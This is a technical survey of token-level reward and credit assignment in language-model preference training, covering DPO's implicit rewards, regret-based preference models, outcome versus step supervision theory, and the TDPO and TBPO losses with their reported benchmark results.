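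The network's shared weights further narrow the range of possible token rewards. The argument above lets every prefix have its own unrelated rewards, but a network uses the same weights for every prefix. If a word's reward never depended on its context, comparing "clear and correct" with "clear and wrong" would reveal the difference in reward between "correct" and "wrong", and enough varied pairs would determine the reward of every word. Real preferences do depend on context. A network may still learn to find errors from response-level labels, but those labels can't confirm that it has found the right ones.

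### What the token log-ratios of a DPO model measure

Response-level labels don't determine token rewards, but they do determine the total reward of each response up to a constant. Given the reference model and β, these totals determine the best model and therefore its token log-ratios. In their token-level derivation of DPO, Rafailov and colleagues worked out what these log-ratios measure.

Start with any token reward r. Let V\*(s_t) be the value of a prefix under the best model, including the penalty for moving away from the reference, and let Q\*(s_t, y_t) be the value of writing y_t next. Writing a token earns its reward and leads to a new prefix, so

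$$Q^*(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}),$$

with V\* equal to zero for a finished response. At each prefix, the best model faces a small version of the RLHF problem in which the next token is the whole response and Q\* is its reward. The solution has the same form as before:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\, e^{(Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_t))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, e^{Q^*(s_t, a)/\beta}.$$

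Rafailov and colleagues fold the reference probability into Q\*, which changes the notation but not the result. Taking logarithms and substituting for Q\* gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

A token's implicit reward is thus its advantage under the best model. It is also the original reward shaped with V\* as the potential. Shaping the original reward with another potential Φ would lower V\* by exactly Φ and leave the advantage unchanged.

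For example, suppose an answer to the shirt question opens with "Subtract" or "Add", and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After "Subtract" it reaches the right price with probability 0.9, and after "Add" with probability 0.1. The right price earns a reward of 2, nothing else earns any, and β is 1. The ideal DPO model then has these implicit rewards:

| Opening | Price | Implicit reward of the opening | Implicit reward of the price | Total |
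|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | right | +0.48 | +0.09 | +0.57 |
| Subtract | wrong | +0.48 | −1.91 | −1.43 |
| Add | right | −0.94 | +1.51 | +0.57 |
| Add | wrong | −0.94 | −0.49 | −1.43 |

Right and wrong answers still differ by 2 in total. But the opening, "Subtract", now has a positive score because it makes the right price more likely, even though it received no reward of its own. This method therefore assigns credit to the opening without token labels.

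However, the scores do not measure correctness. The right price gets +1.51 after "Add" but only +0.09 after "Subtract", where the reference model would probably have written it anyway. The scores also average below zero for tokens sampled from the reference model. At any prefix, their mean implicit reward is −β times the KL divergence from the reference to the trained model. This mean is −0.23 for the opening word here, so a slightly negative score is normal for an acceptable token.

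Rafailov and colleagues use this average to explain why preferred responses often become less likely during DPO. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble its outputs. In their summarisation run, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell during DPO when this fine-tuning came first. Without it, the implicit rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero. The average forces preferred responses to become less likely only to the extent that they resemble the reference model's outputs, so this explanation is compatible with the causes of likelihood displacement already described.

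DPO can provably represent any dense reward up to shaping, provided the two responses start from the same prompt and run to the end. For any token reward, there is a set of log-ratios that gives the same preferences and the same best model, but these log-ratios reflect each token's advantage rather than the share of the reward the labeller originally assigned to it.

Schemes that spread a response's score over its tokens have the same property. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives each token the change in a reward model's score when that token is added. In its example, the whole answer to "Was Walt Disney the original creator of Mickey Mouse?" scores 0.8, and most of the credit goes to "Yes". This is potential-based shaping, so the best model is the same as with a single reward at the end. DPO can represent any such redistribution, but only in the sense that all of them lead to the same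 ideal DPO model, so a DPO model can't show that one redistribution is more faithful than another.

Every language model's log-ratios are optimal advantages for some reward, even if the model is badly trained, because the log-ratios can themselves serve as the reward for which it is optimal. This property is therefore informative only if the model has fitted the preferences well, across far more responses than any dataset contains. Rafailov and colleagues write that the training data determines how close the learned advantage is to the true one.

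### Can a DPO model find errors?

The direct evidence is a demonstration with an edited summary. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had told an interviewer that they expected 38,000 to 45,000 dollars, was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job, and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers edited a correct summary of this post, changing the offer to 250,000 dollars and the job to a management position, and coloured each token by its implicit reward.

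The tokens of the two false statements stood out, while the scores of the other tokens changed little. The false job title stood out even though it came after the false salary, so the first error had not disrupted the scores of everything that followed. This is at least what one would hope to see from a model trained only on whole-summary labels.

The example shows very little about how often implicit rewards identify errors. The researchers describe the result as qualitative and call for larger studies. They chose the edit themselves, and both errors flatly contradict the source, which probably makes them easier to find than a misleading emphasis or a weak argument. An omission would be harder still to find, because there is no token to mark. A colour map also doesn't give the rate of missed errors or false alarms. Measuring those would require inserting errors at known places in many responses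 and comparing the implicit rewards with a simple baseline, such as each token's log-probability under the reference model.

A search experiment in the same paper provides indirect evidence. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. If a DPO model's token probabilities account for future reward, searching for a more probable response should also find a better one. Rafailov and colleagues generated summaries for 256 held-out posts and asked GPT-4 to compare them with the preferred summaries in the dataset. Keeping five candidates raised win rates by 10 to 15 percent over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell. The experiment tested only DPO-trained models, so it doesn't show how much beam search would have helped before DPO.

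### Judging rewards and judging decisions

The argument so far has assumed that people prefer the response with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far a piece of behaviour departs from the best possible decisions. They call this departure regret. When each action has only one possible result, the regret of a segment that runs from state s_a to state s_b is

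$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_a) - \Big[\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_b)\Big],$$

where V\* is now the best achievable future reward, with no penalty for leaving a reference model. The segment with less regret is more likely to win, according to the same logistic formula as before.

One of their examples has two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, so summed reward ranks the first clip higher. Regret ranks the second higher because it also counts the state in which each clip ends. The same difference can arise between two half-written solutions that contain no false statements, if one uses a method that cannot work.

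The two theories make the same predictions for complete responses to one prompt, because both responses start with the same value and end with a value of zero, and adding a token has only one possible result. Response-level labels therefore can't show which theory describes the labellers, and a developer who uses these labels doesn't need to know. The choice of theory matters when labellers compare unfinished segments.

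Knox and colleagues also asked which kind of preference would be more informative, given unlimited comparisons among all segments of a fixed length. Preferences based on regret are always enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Only segments in which every action is optimal have zero regret, so these segments rank highest and show which actions are optimal in each state.

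Preferences based on summed reward can fail to do this. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. Labellers who make no mistakes rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then be worse than the safe option on average. This case doesn't arise in text, where writing a token has no random result.

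Another failure does carry over. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length. Yet an agent that receives −1 per step should reach its goal quickly, while one that receives +1 should never reach it. A developer who compared only text segments of equal length could not tell whether an extra token raised or lowered the total reward. Comparisons between whole responses of different lengths do contain that information.

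The human evidence comes from a game in which Knox and colleagues taught crowdworkers to steer a delivery van around a grid. Most moves cost money, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50. The workers then chose between pairs of short routes. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out choices, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the recorded choice a probability of 57% and the summed-reward model 54%, so regret fits better but neither fits closely. Reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when the training set was small. With large training sets, both models always did well.

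People can learn to judge routes by their summed reward or by their regret. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some participants each route's summed reward or its regret, and taught others to calculate one of the two. Both methods moved choices towards the intended preference model, though people taught to use summed reward did not provide better data for learning the reward. In a different game, participants taught summed reward still followed their training but those taught regret did not, perhaps because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question also worked in some settings. These results come from simple games, but they suggest that instructions for labelling segments should specify whether to judge what a passage contains or where it leads.

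If people judge by regret but a developer assumes they judge by summed reward, the fitted function estimates an action's advantage rather than its reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this mistake does little harm. Using the exact advantage as a reward leads to the same best policies, and an agent learns faster from it because each action's score already takes the future into account.

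Estimated advantages are riskier because the best action in each state should have an advantage of exactly zero, and if errors make it slightly positive, the agent can collect more reward by looping forever. A language model can't loop in this way because a text prefix never repeats, but small positive scores on every token could similarly favour long answers. Knox and colleagues treat a complete reply in a conversation as one action in their account of language models, so it does not show that ordinary reward models learn the advantages of tokens.

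### Outcome labels and step labels in theory

A developer may not care which token rewards are true as long as the trained model is good. The main question is then how many labels training needs. Theorists compare outcome supervision, where the learner sees only the total reward for each attempt at a task, with process supervision, where it sees the reward for each of the attempt's H steps.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under certain conditions, outcome labels need more data than step labels only by a factor that grows as a fixed power of H, not exponentially. Their method fits a step-level reward model whose sums match the recorded totals, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and then runs any algorithm designed for step labels. With high probability, its error in estimating the total reward of a policy π is at most about

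$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here n is the number of attempts in the data, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π takes that action in that state to how often the policy that produced the data does.

The result depends mainly on coverage, which compares how often π and the data make the same choices. Suppose a task has ten steps with two actions at each, the data comes from random choices, and π always goes left. If the state is just the step number, π goes left twice as often as the data does, so C is 2. But π goes left on all ten steps 1,024 times as often as the data does. Many earlier analyses of preference learning depended on this larger ratio, for complete attempts. Jia and colleagues need only the ratio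 for single actions, because attempts pass through the same state by different routes. If the reward model had erratic errors before or after that state, those errors could not cancel on every route, and the total rewards would be wrong too.

For a language model, the state is the whole prefix. The prefix includes every earlier choice, so different sequences of choices never lead to the same state, and in the ten-step example C returns to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-level language models their measure of coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole responses. Step labels depend on the same coefficient in the worst case, so the comparison still holds, but it provides little guidance when both requirements are extremely large. Coverage would improve if the state recorded only the meaning of the text so far, but the theorem would then require later steps and rewards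 to depend on that meaning alone.

The result also extends to Bradley-Terry preferences and to DPO, with an extra factor of V e^{2V} in the error, where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 at V = 1 and about 110,000 at V = 5. Jia and colleagues regard the exponential growth as inherent in the Bradley-Terry model. When one response has a much higher reward than the other, the label is almost certain to favor it, so the label gives little information about the size of the difference. The proofs also assume that the true reward, or the best policy in the case of DPO, is among the candidates, and that training finds the best fit exactly. Training a neural network with a finite run of gradient descent doesn't guarantee either condition.

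*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that, with outcome labels and good coverage, getting within ε of the best total reward takes on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts, where H is the number of steps. No method can do better in the worst case. For step labels, the paper cites a lower bound of H³/ε². Doubling the number of steps multiplies the first figure by 16 and the second by 8. The extra factor of H comes from compressing the step rewards into a single total, because the noise in that total can be as large as the total itself and blurs the estimate for every step. Step labels save the full factor only if some algorithm attains their lower bound.

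Ren and Xie prove their upper bound for an algorithm that conservatively estimates the value of actions the data rarely covers, which differs from both DPO and PPO. The proof assumes a fixed dataset and function classes rich enough to represent the true rewards and values. A version for preferences has the same dependence on H, multiplied by constants from the Bradley-Terry model. The rates describe how difficulty grows with length in the worst case and don't determine how many pairs a particular training run will need.

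The same paper shows that outcome labels can fail badly when success requires every step to be right, so that the total is a product of ones and zeros. Any learner may then need a number of attempts proportional to 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even with good coverage and no randomness in the task. With 20 steps, it may need at least 262,144 attempts before its expected shortfall from the best success rate can drop below one in eight. The task resembles guessing the code to a combination lock when every wrong combination gives the same feedback, whereas step labels would reveal each digit separately.

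A trained language model rarely has to find a correct mathematical proof by blind guessing, even though one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. If it already solves a third of its problems, for example, it has enough successes and failures to learn from. It can also apply what it learns about one step to similar steps elsewhere, which is impossible in the worst case.

### How far back an outcome can reach

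Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about early steps. Emadi asks how many final outcomes it takes to tell whether step t was good or bad, and proves that the number n must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

whenever the signal that remains at the end, η^{H−t}Δ², is at most 1. In this formula, ε is the acceptable testing error and Δ² measures how different the good and bad versions of the step are at first. The contraction rate η is the share of that difference that can survive each later step. Because η is below 1, the required number grows exponentially with the distance to the end. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million outcomes, the limit is about 110 steps. At η = 0.7, it drops to 32.

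The bound assumes that the reasoning moves between abstract states, such as the claims established so far, that the next state depends only on the current one, and that every step blurs the difference between good and bad starting points. If a copying error always led to a wrong answer and a correct copy always led to a right one, that difference would not blur, η would be 1 and the limit would disappear. The theorem does not contradict the one by Jia and colleagues. Emadi places this setting outside theirs because coverage here worsens exponentially with length.

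If only the answer counts, misjudging a step whose effect is too small to detect matters little on its own. At the 110-step limit in the example, the difference between a good and a bad step can change the final success rate by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Many such effects could add up, however, and when success is rare, even a tiny difference may account for most of it. If the reasoning itself must be sound, an early mistake matters even when later steps repair it, and step labels then provide information that outcomes barely contain.

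If a program can check final answers, a developer can obtain step scores without collecting step labels. The model generates many continuations from just before and just after a step, and the change in their success rate estimates the step's advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage under any policy is a valid step reward, meaning that maximising it leads to the same best policy as the original reward. If the estimates are accurate across the relevant states, the result is nearly optimal. The paper also shows that Q-values can fail as step rewards. Intuitively, rewarding a model at every step for its chance of success counts the same chance repeatedly, so a route that looks promising for longer can outscore one that ends better.

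Emadi shows that parallel continuations whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ count as at most 1/ρ independent ones, so at ρ = 0.1 even a thousand continuations count as fewer than ten. Continuations sampled independently from one exact prefix are uncorrelated given that prefix. The limit applies when a developer wants to judge an idea in general but has sampled from only one wording of it. Varying the wording then helps more than adding continuations.

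## Writing a Bradley-Terry loss at the token level

Researchers use "token-level Bradley-Terry" for both a per-token model, which makes a separate comparison at every position, and a decomposed response-level model, which adds up token scores and makes one comparison per pair. The name alone therefore doesn't tell a developer what a method compares. Token-level Direct Preference Optimization (TDPO) is a decomposed response-level model, as DPO is. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it as converting the Bradley-Terry model into a token-level one, and Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write that it applies the preference loss at the token level. But Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, point out that it still weights all tokens equally.

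### One comparison or many

Suppose each response has two tokens. At position one, the preferred response's token scores 2 more than the rejected response's token, and at position two it scores 1 less. The decomposed model adds the differences and gives the preferred response a σ(2 − 1) = 0.73 chance of winning. The per-token model gives it a 0.88 chance at position one and a 0.27 chance at position two. If the two comparisons are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

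| Position one | Position two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred wins | Preferred wins | 0.24 |
| Preferred wins | Rejected wins | 0.64 |
| Rejected wins | Preferred wins | 0.03 |
| Rejected wins | Rejected wins | 0.09 |

The preferred response wins at both positions with probability 0.24, and the rejected response does so with probability 0.09. These probabilities don't sum to one because each response wins one position about two-thirds of the time. The labeller provides only a preference between whole responses, and the per-token model has no rule for deriving one from a split result.

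### TDPO as a difference of summed advantages

TDPO scores each token by its advantage under the reference model. Write V_ref, Q_ref and A_ref for the value, Q-value and advantage when the reference model writes everything that follows. Each advantage is the token's reward shaped with V_ref as the potential, so replacing rewards with advantages leaves every preference probability unchanged:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t A_{\text{ref}}(s_{w,t}, y_{w,t}) - \sum_t A_{\text{ref}}(s_{l,t}, y_{l,t})\Big).$$

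The next step is to express the advantages in terms of the language model's probabilities. At each prefix, Zeng and colleagues solve the same small version of the RLHF problem as in the token-level derivation of DPO, but with Q_ref as the next token's reward. If π\* is the solution,

$$Q_{\text{ref}}(s,z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s).$$

This target differs slightly from the ideal RLHF model, because Q_ref assumes that the reference model writes everything after the current token. In the earlier example, where an answer opens with "Subtract" or "Add", the probability of "Subtract" is 0.80 under the ideal RLHF model and 0.83 under TDPO's target.

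The normalising term Z(s) now depends on the prefix. Once the two responses diverge, their prefixes differ and the terms no longer cancel between them, as they do in DPO. They cancel within each advantage instead. V_ref(s) is the average of Q_ref(s, z) over the reference model's own tokens, so it contains the same β log Z(s), and subtracting it gives

$$A_{\text{ref}}(s,z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

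Tokens sampled from the reference model have a negative average implicit reward, and the KL term offsets this so that they score zero on average. DPO doesn't need the term because its log-ratios measure advantages under the best model rather than the reference.

Summing the KL term over a response gives what Zeng and colleagues call the sequential KL divergence:

$$D(x,y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

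With the model in training in place of the ideal one, the first version of the method, TDPO₁, puts the following margin into the usual logistic loss:

$$m_1 = u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l) - \beta\big[D(x,y_l) - D(x,y_w)\big].$$

Zeng and colleagues had seen DPO-trained models drift from the reference faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones, and the new term counteracts this. But it also encourages drift on preferred responses, since a larger D(x, y_w) increases the margin. The second version, TDPO₂, removes that incentive by treating D(x, y_w) as a constant when it computes gradients. It also multiplies the whole term by a number α:

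$$m_2 = u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l) - \alpha\beta\big[D(x,y_l) - \text{sg}\,D(x,y_w)\big],$$

where sg marks the quantity that gradients do not pass through.

Suppose a rejected token has a probability of 0.50 under the reference model but only 0.01 under the model being trained. Ignoring the coefficient shared by the whole pair, DPO still pushes the token's raw score down with a strength of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, compared with about 0.75 for TDPO₂ with α = 0.5 and 0.50 for TDPO₁. TDPO therefore pushes less than DPO does on rejected tokens that the model already rarely generates.

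However, TDPO doesn't identify which tokens were mistakes. Every token log-ratio in the pair has the same coefficient, and every position's KL term has the same weight. At the start of training, when the trained model and the reference are identical, both the KL divergence and its gradient are zero, so the first TDPO update is the same as DPO's.

The code listing in the TDPO paper's appendix does not sum over positions before applying the logistic function. Anyone who copies it literally will compute a separate comparison at each position instead of the loss that Zeng and colleagues derive.

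### The original TDPO results

The 2024 experiments mostly tested whether TDPO could raise reward without the model drifting as far or losing variety in its outputs. In the first experiment, GPT-2 Large completed film reviews from the IMDb dataset, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive endings. Both versions of TDPO earned more reward than DPO for a given divergence from the reference model. Setting α to 1 or more made the reward harder to optimise, so Zeng and colleagues used 0.5 in later experiments.

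They then trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH, a set of dialogues with preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured diversity by the entropy of 25 sampled responses and alignment by accuracy relative to the dataset's preferred responses:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a forward KL penalty | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.08 | 4.727 |
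| TDPO₂ | 67.33 | 4.915 |

Most of the gain in diversity probably comes from the direction of the KL divergence, because the forward KL version of DPO, which has no token-level derivation, has nearly the same entropy as TDPO₁. The large gain in accuracy appears only with the two changes that define TDPO₂, and neither assigns credit to particular tokens. In pairwise comparisons on MT-Bench judged by GPT-4, TDPO₂ also won more often than DPO, PPO and TDPO₁. These results are reasonable evidence for controlling divergence at each prefix, but they don't show that TDPO can locate the good and bad parts of a response.

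### TBPO's comparison at each position

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, object that a single comparison leaves the quality of each decision implicit. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It gives the comparison at position t its own probability:

$$P(y_{w,t} \succ y_{l,t} \mid s_{w,t}, s_{l,t}) = \sigma\big(S(s_{w,t}, y_{w,t}) - S(s_{l,t}, y_{l,t})\big).$$

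The loss compares tokens at the same position in the two responses, such as the fifth token of each, and S scores each token in its own context. The TBPO-Q variant uses Q_ref as the score, and the TBPO-A variant uses the advantage A_ref.

The two scores can give different preference probabilities for the same tokens. Suppose the preferred answer reads "it costs 15, since 25% of 20 is 5" and the rejected one reads "it costs 25, since 25% of 20 is 5". A correct price earns a reward of 1, given at the end of the answer. Every word after the price has a Q-value of 1 in the preferred answer and 0 in the rejected one, so TBPO-Q gives each of these words a 0.73 chance of beating its copy in the rejected answer. Their advantages are all zero in both answers, so TBPO-A gives them an even chance.

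If the reward instead arrived with the price itself, the Q-values of the later words would be zero in both answers, and TBPO-Q would also give a preference probability of one half for those words. Unlike those in TBPO-A, the probabilities in TBPO-Q therefore depend on when the reward arrives, which response-level labels do not specify.

### Correcting for different prefixes

Both scores have to become functions of the language model. Nguyen and colleagues reuse TDPO's formulas for Q_ref and A_ref. Write ℓ_{w,t} and ℓ_{l,t} for the two token log-ratios at position t. The margin at that position is

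$$m_t = \beta\big[\ell_{w,t} - \ell_{l,t} + c(s_{w,t}) - c(s_{l,t})\big],$$

where the correction c(s) is log Z(s) in TBPO-Q and KL(π_ref(·|s) ‖ π\*(·|s)) in TBPO-A. If both tokens followed the same prefix, the corrections would cancel. They remain because each response has its own prefix.

Nguyen and colleagues write the same thing as a ratio, R_t = e^{−m_t}, which contains a factor they call the per-state weight:

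$$w_t = e^{\,c(s_{l,t}) - c(s_{w,t})}.$$

In TBPO-Q, w_t shifts the margin rather than directly multiplying a token's gradient, despite its name. When the preferred prefix already looks better, the shift favors the preferred token, so a smaller log-ratio is enough to fit the preference.

Computing Z(s) would require the Q-value of every possible next token, and these values are unknown. TBPO-Q therefore trains a small network to predict log Z(s) from the language model's last hidden state. The network has one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and its gradients stop before they reach the language model, so that the language model doesn't use capacity on this prediction.

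TBPO-A replaces the ideal model with the one being trained and estimates the KL divergence from a single token. If the trained model gives a token ρ times the reference model's probability, the estimate is ρ − 1 − log ρ, which is 0.31 when the probability doubles and 0.19 when it halves. The estimate is correct on average if the tokens are sampled from the reference model, but tokens from a dataset that other models wrote would bias it. TDPO's code computes the same divergence exactly, using probabilities that both models already produce. In the authors' timings, TDPO took 2 hours 29 minutes and TBPO-A took 2 hours 38 minutes, so a developer may have little reason to use the estimate.

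Nguyen and colleagues attribute the similar performance of the two variants to their targeting the same correction. The corrections are related but not equal. Subtracting one score formula from the other gives

$$\beta \log Z(s) = V_{\text{ref}}(s) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

so TBPO-Q's correction also contains the value of the prefix.

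### The Bregman loss and the cut at the shorter response

TBPO takes its loss from Kim and colleagues, who treat preference training as estimating a ratio, namely the probability that the preferred response loses divided by the probability that it wins. The Bregman divergence measures the error in such an estimate, and it has a different form for each choice of a strictly convex function h. Kim and colleagues proved that with a sufficiently flexible model, every choice leads to the same optimum as DPO. Their loss, which Nguyen and colleagues apply at each position and then average, is

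$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(h'(R_t)R_t - h(R_t) - h'(1/R_t)\Big)\right], \qquad T = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|).$$

One choice of h gives log(1 + R_t), which is DPO's logistic loss at a single position. TBPO's default settings, λ = 0 and s = 4 in a family that Kim and colleagues devised, give

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(R_t + \log R_t\big) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(e^{-m_t} - m_t\big),$$

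apart from a constant. The number 4 makes the initial gradient the same size as with the logistic loss. After that, the strength of the push depends on the margin:

| Margin at a position | Logistic loss | TBPO default |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 5.27 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The default loss pushes very hard when the preferred token is far behind, and its push never falls below 0.25, however far ahead that token is. In practice, the push probably varies only mildly between tokens. With β at 0.1 and no correction, the log-ratios must differ by 10 to give a margin of 1. When they differ by 4, the push is about 0.42 if the preferred token is ahead and 0.62 if it is behind.

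The choice of loss is unlikely to explain TBPO's results by itself. When Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on whole responses, the unscaled λ = 0 loss had a win rate of 48.5 percent against the dataset's preferred responses, the same as DPO. The best loss in their scaled family reached 57.0 percent.

The loss averages over T positions, so tokens of the longer response beyond position T get no direct training signal. When the preferred response is longer, those tokens may include its conclusion. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports mean lengths in UltraFeedback of 269 tokens for preferred responses and 235 for rejected ones. On average, at least 34 tokens of each preferred response, or about an eighth, therefore fall beyond the cutoff. Developers whose training responses end with the decisive result should check how often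 the cutoff removes it.

Another limitation of matching tokens by position is that one extra word at the start of a response shifts every later comparison, so tokens with the same role may never be compared. TBPO also doesn't remove DPO's conflicting training signals for words that both responses contain, which *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce. TBPO compares each shared word with whichever token is at the same position in the other response.

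### Problems with the recursive formula

To connect its many comparisons to the single label, TBPO defines the probability that one prefix beats another as a product:

$$P(y_{w,\le t} \succ y_{l,\le t} \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(y_{w,i} \succ y_{l,i} \mid s_{w,i}, s_{l,i}).$$

Nguyen and colleagues also write the formula recursively, multiplying the probability so far by a new factor for each token. The result is the probability that one response wins at every position, not the probability that a labeller prefers it. The preference probabilities for the two responses must sum to 1, but in the two-token example the formula gives 0.24 in one direction and 0.09 in the other. For two equally good responses of 100 tokens, it gives 0.5 to the power of 100, or less than one in 10³⁰, when the probability that a labeller prefers either one should be 0.5.

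The two products, 0.24 and 0.09, still have the right ratio. Before rounding, it is e¹, or about 2.7, the same as the ratio of 0.73 to 0.27 in the decomposed model. The proof that TBPO recovers the best model multiplies these ratios rather than the probabilities, so replacing the product with the decomposed formula would repair the definition without changing that step.

The proof that the trainable loss is equivalent to the ideal one has a more serious gap. The ideal loss contains the true ratio at each position, which is unobserved. Nguyen and colleagues eliminate it by swapping the roles of the two responses at position t, as Kim and colleagues do for whole responses. This works at the first position, because both prefixes are the prompt. At later positions, the swap also changes which prefix counts as the winner, but the proof keeps the old probability for that outcome. The two losses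 therefore need not be equivalent after the first token, so the guarantee of an optimal token-level model does not carry over to the loss TBPO trains on.

### When the better response contains worse tokens

TBPO treats the preferred response's token as the winner at every position up to the cut, even though the preferred response can be worse at many of those positions. For instance, it may ramble before reaching the right answer, while the rejected response is concise until its one error.

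Nguyen and colleagues reply that they use the label to derive a series of comparisons between progressively longer prefixes, rather than copying it onto every token as a definitive judgment. They say that each token therefore keeps its context, and that the correction stops the model from attributing the whole preference to one step. They concede that a naive decomposition could overemphasise tokens that look good locally but lead to a worse response, and describe TBPO as a surrogate for the response-level preference.

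The reply is partly right, and the two-token example shows where. With enough data, the loss pushes the margin at each position towards the log-odds that the preferred response wins, given both responses up to that point. Suppose the log-odds after the first token are 2, because later tokens usually favour neither side. If the true difference between the second tokens is −1, the labeller's log-odds after them are 2 − 1 = 1. The loss therefore pushes the margin at the second position towards 1 instead of −1.

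A good correction can solve this. If TBPO-Q's small network estimates that the first prefix is ahead by 2, the log-ratios only have to supply the remaining −1, and the model learns that the second token was worse. Without a correction, the log-ratios have to supply the full +1, so the model learns to favour the worse token. TBPO-A can at best partly solve the problem, because its correction measures how far the model has moved from the reference, not how good the prefix is.

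So the defence depends on how well the small network predicts the value of prefixes. In principle, only one answer is right, because the next-token probabilities must add up to one. But a preference dataset rarely contains many continuations of the same prefix, and the network could instead learn to recognise which prefixes come from preferred responses in the training set. A direct test would insert known errors into preferred responses and check whether TBPO lowers the probability of those errors. Nguyen and colleagues report no such test.

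### TBPO's benchmark results

Nguyen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and Llama 3 8B on a related dataset. They compared TBPO with DPO, TDPO, BPO (the response-level method of Kim and colleagues), and TIS-DPO, which weights each token by its estimated reward. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and maths.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Training time relative to DPO |
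|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.59 | 63.82 | not reported |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 | 1.00 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 | 1.33 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 | 3.04 |
| BPO | 58.29 | 65.72 | not reported |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 | 1.54 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 | 1.41 |

TBPO has the highest average with both models. TDPO beats DPO by 1.67 points with Llama but trails it by 0.89 with Mistral, mainly because of a drop from 34.87 to 28.65 on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. TDPO's advantage over DPO in the 2024 experiments did not hold reliably for these models and benchmarks.

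The Mistral gain is modest and uneven. TBPO-Q beats DPO by 1.65 points on average, and nearly half of that comes from GSM8K, where it scored 39.34. With Llama the gains are larger and broader, at 4.14 points over DPO and 2.47 over TDPO, though TDPO did better on one benchmark, HellaSwag. The standard errors Nguyen and colleagues give for the individual benchmarks imply an error of about half a point for each average. These errors reflect the limited number of questions, not how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs. Five of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they are weak evidence of the quality of what the model writes.

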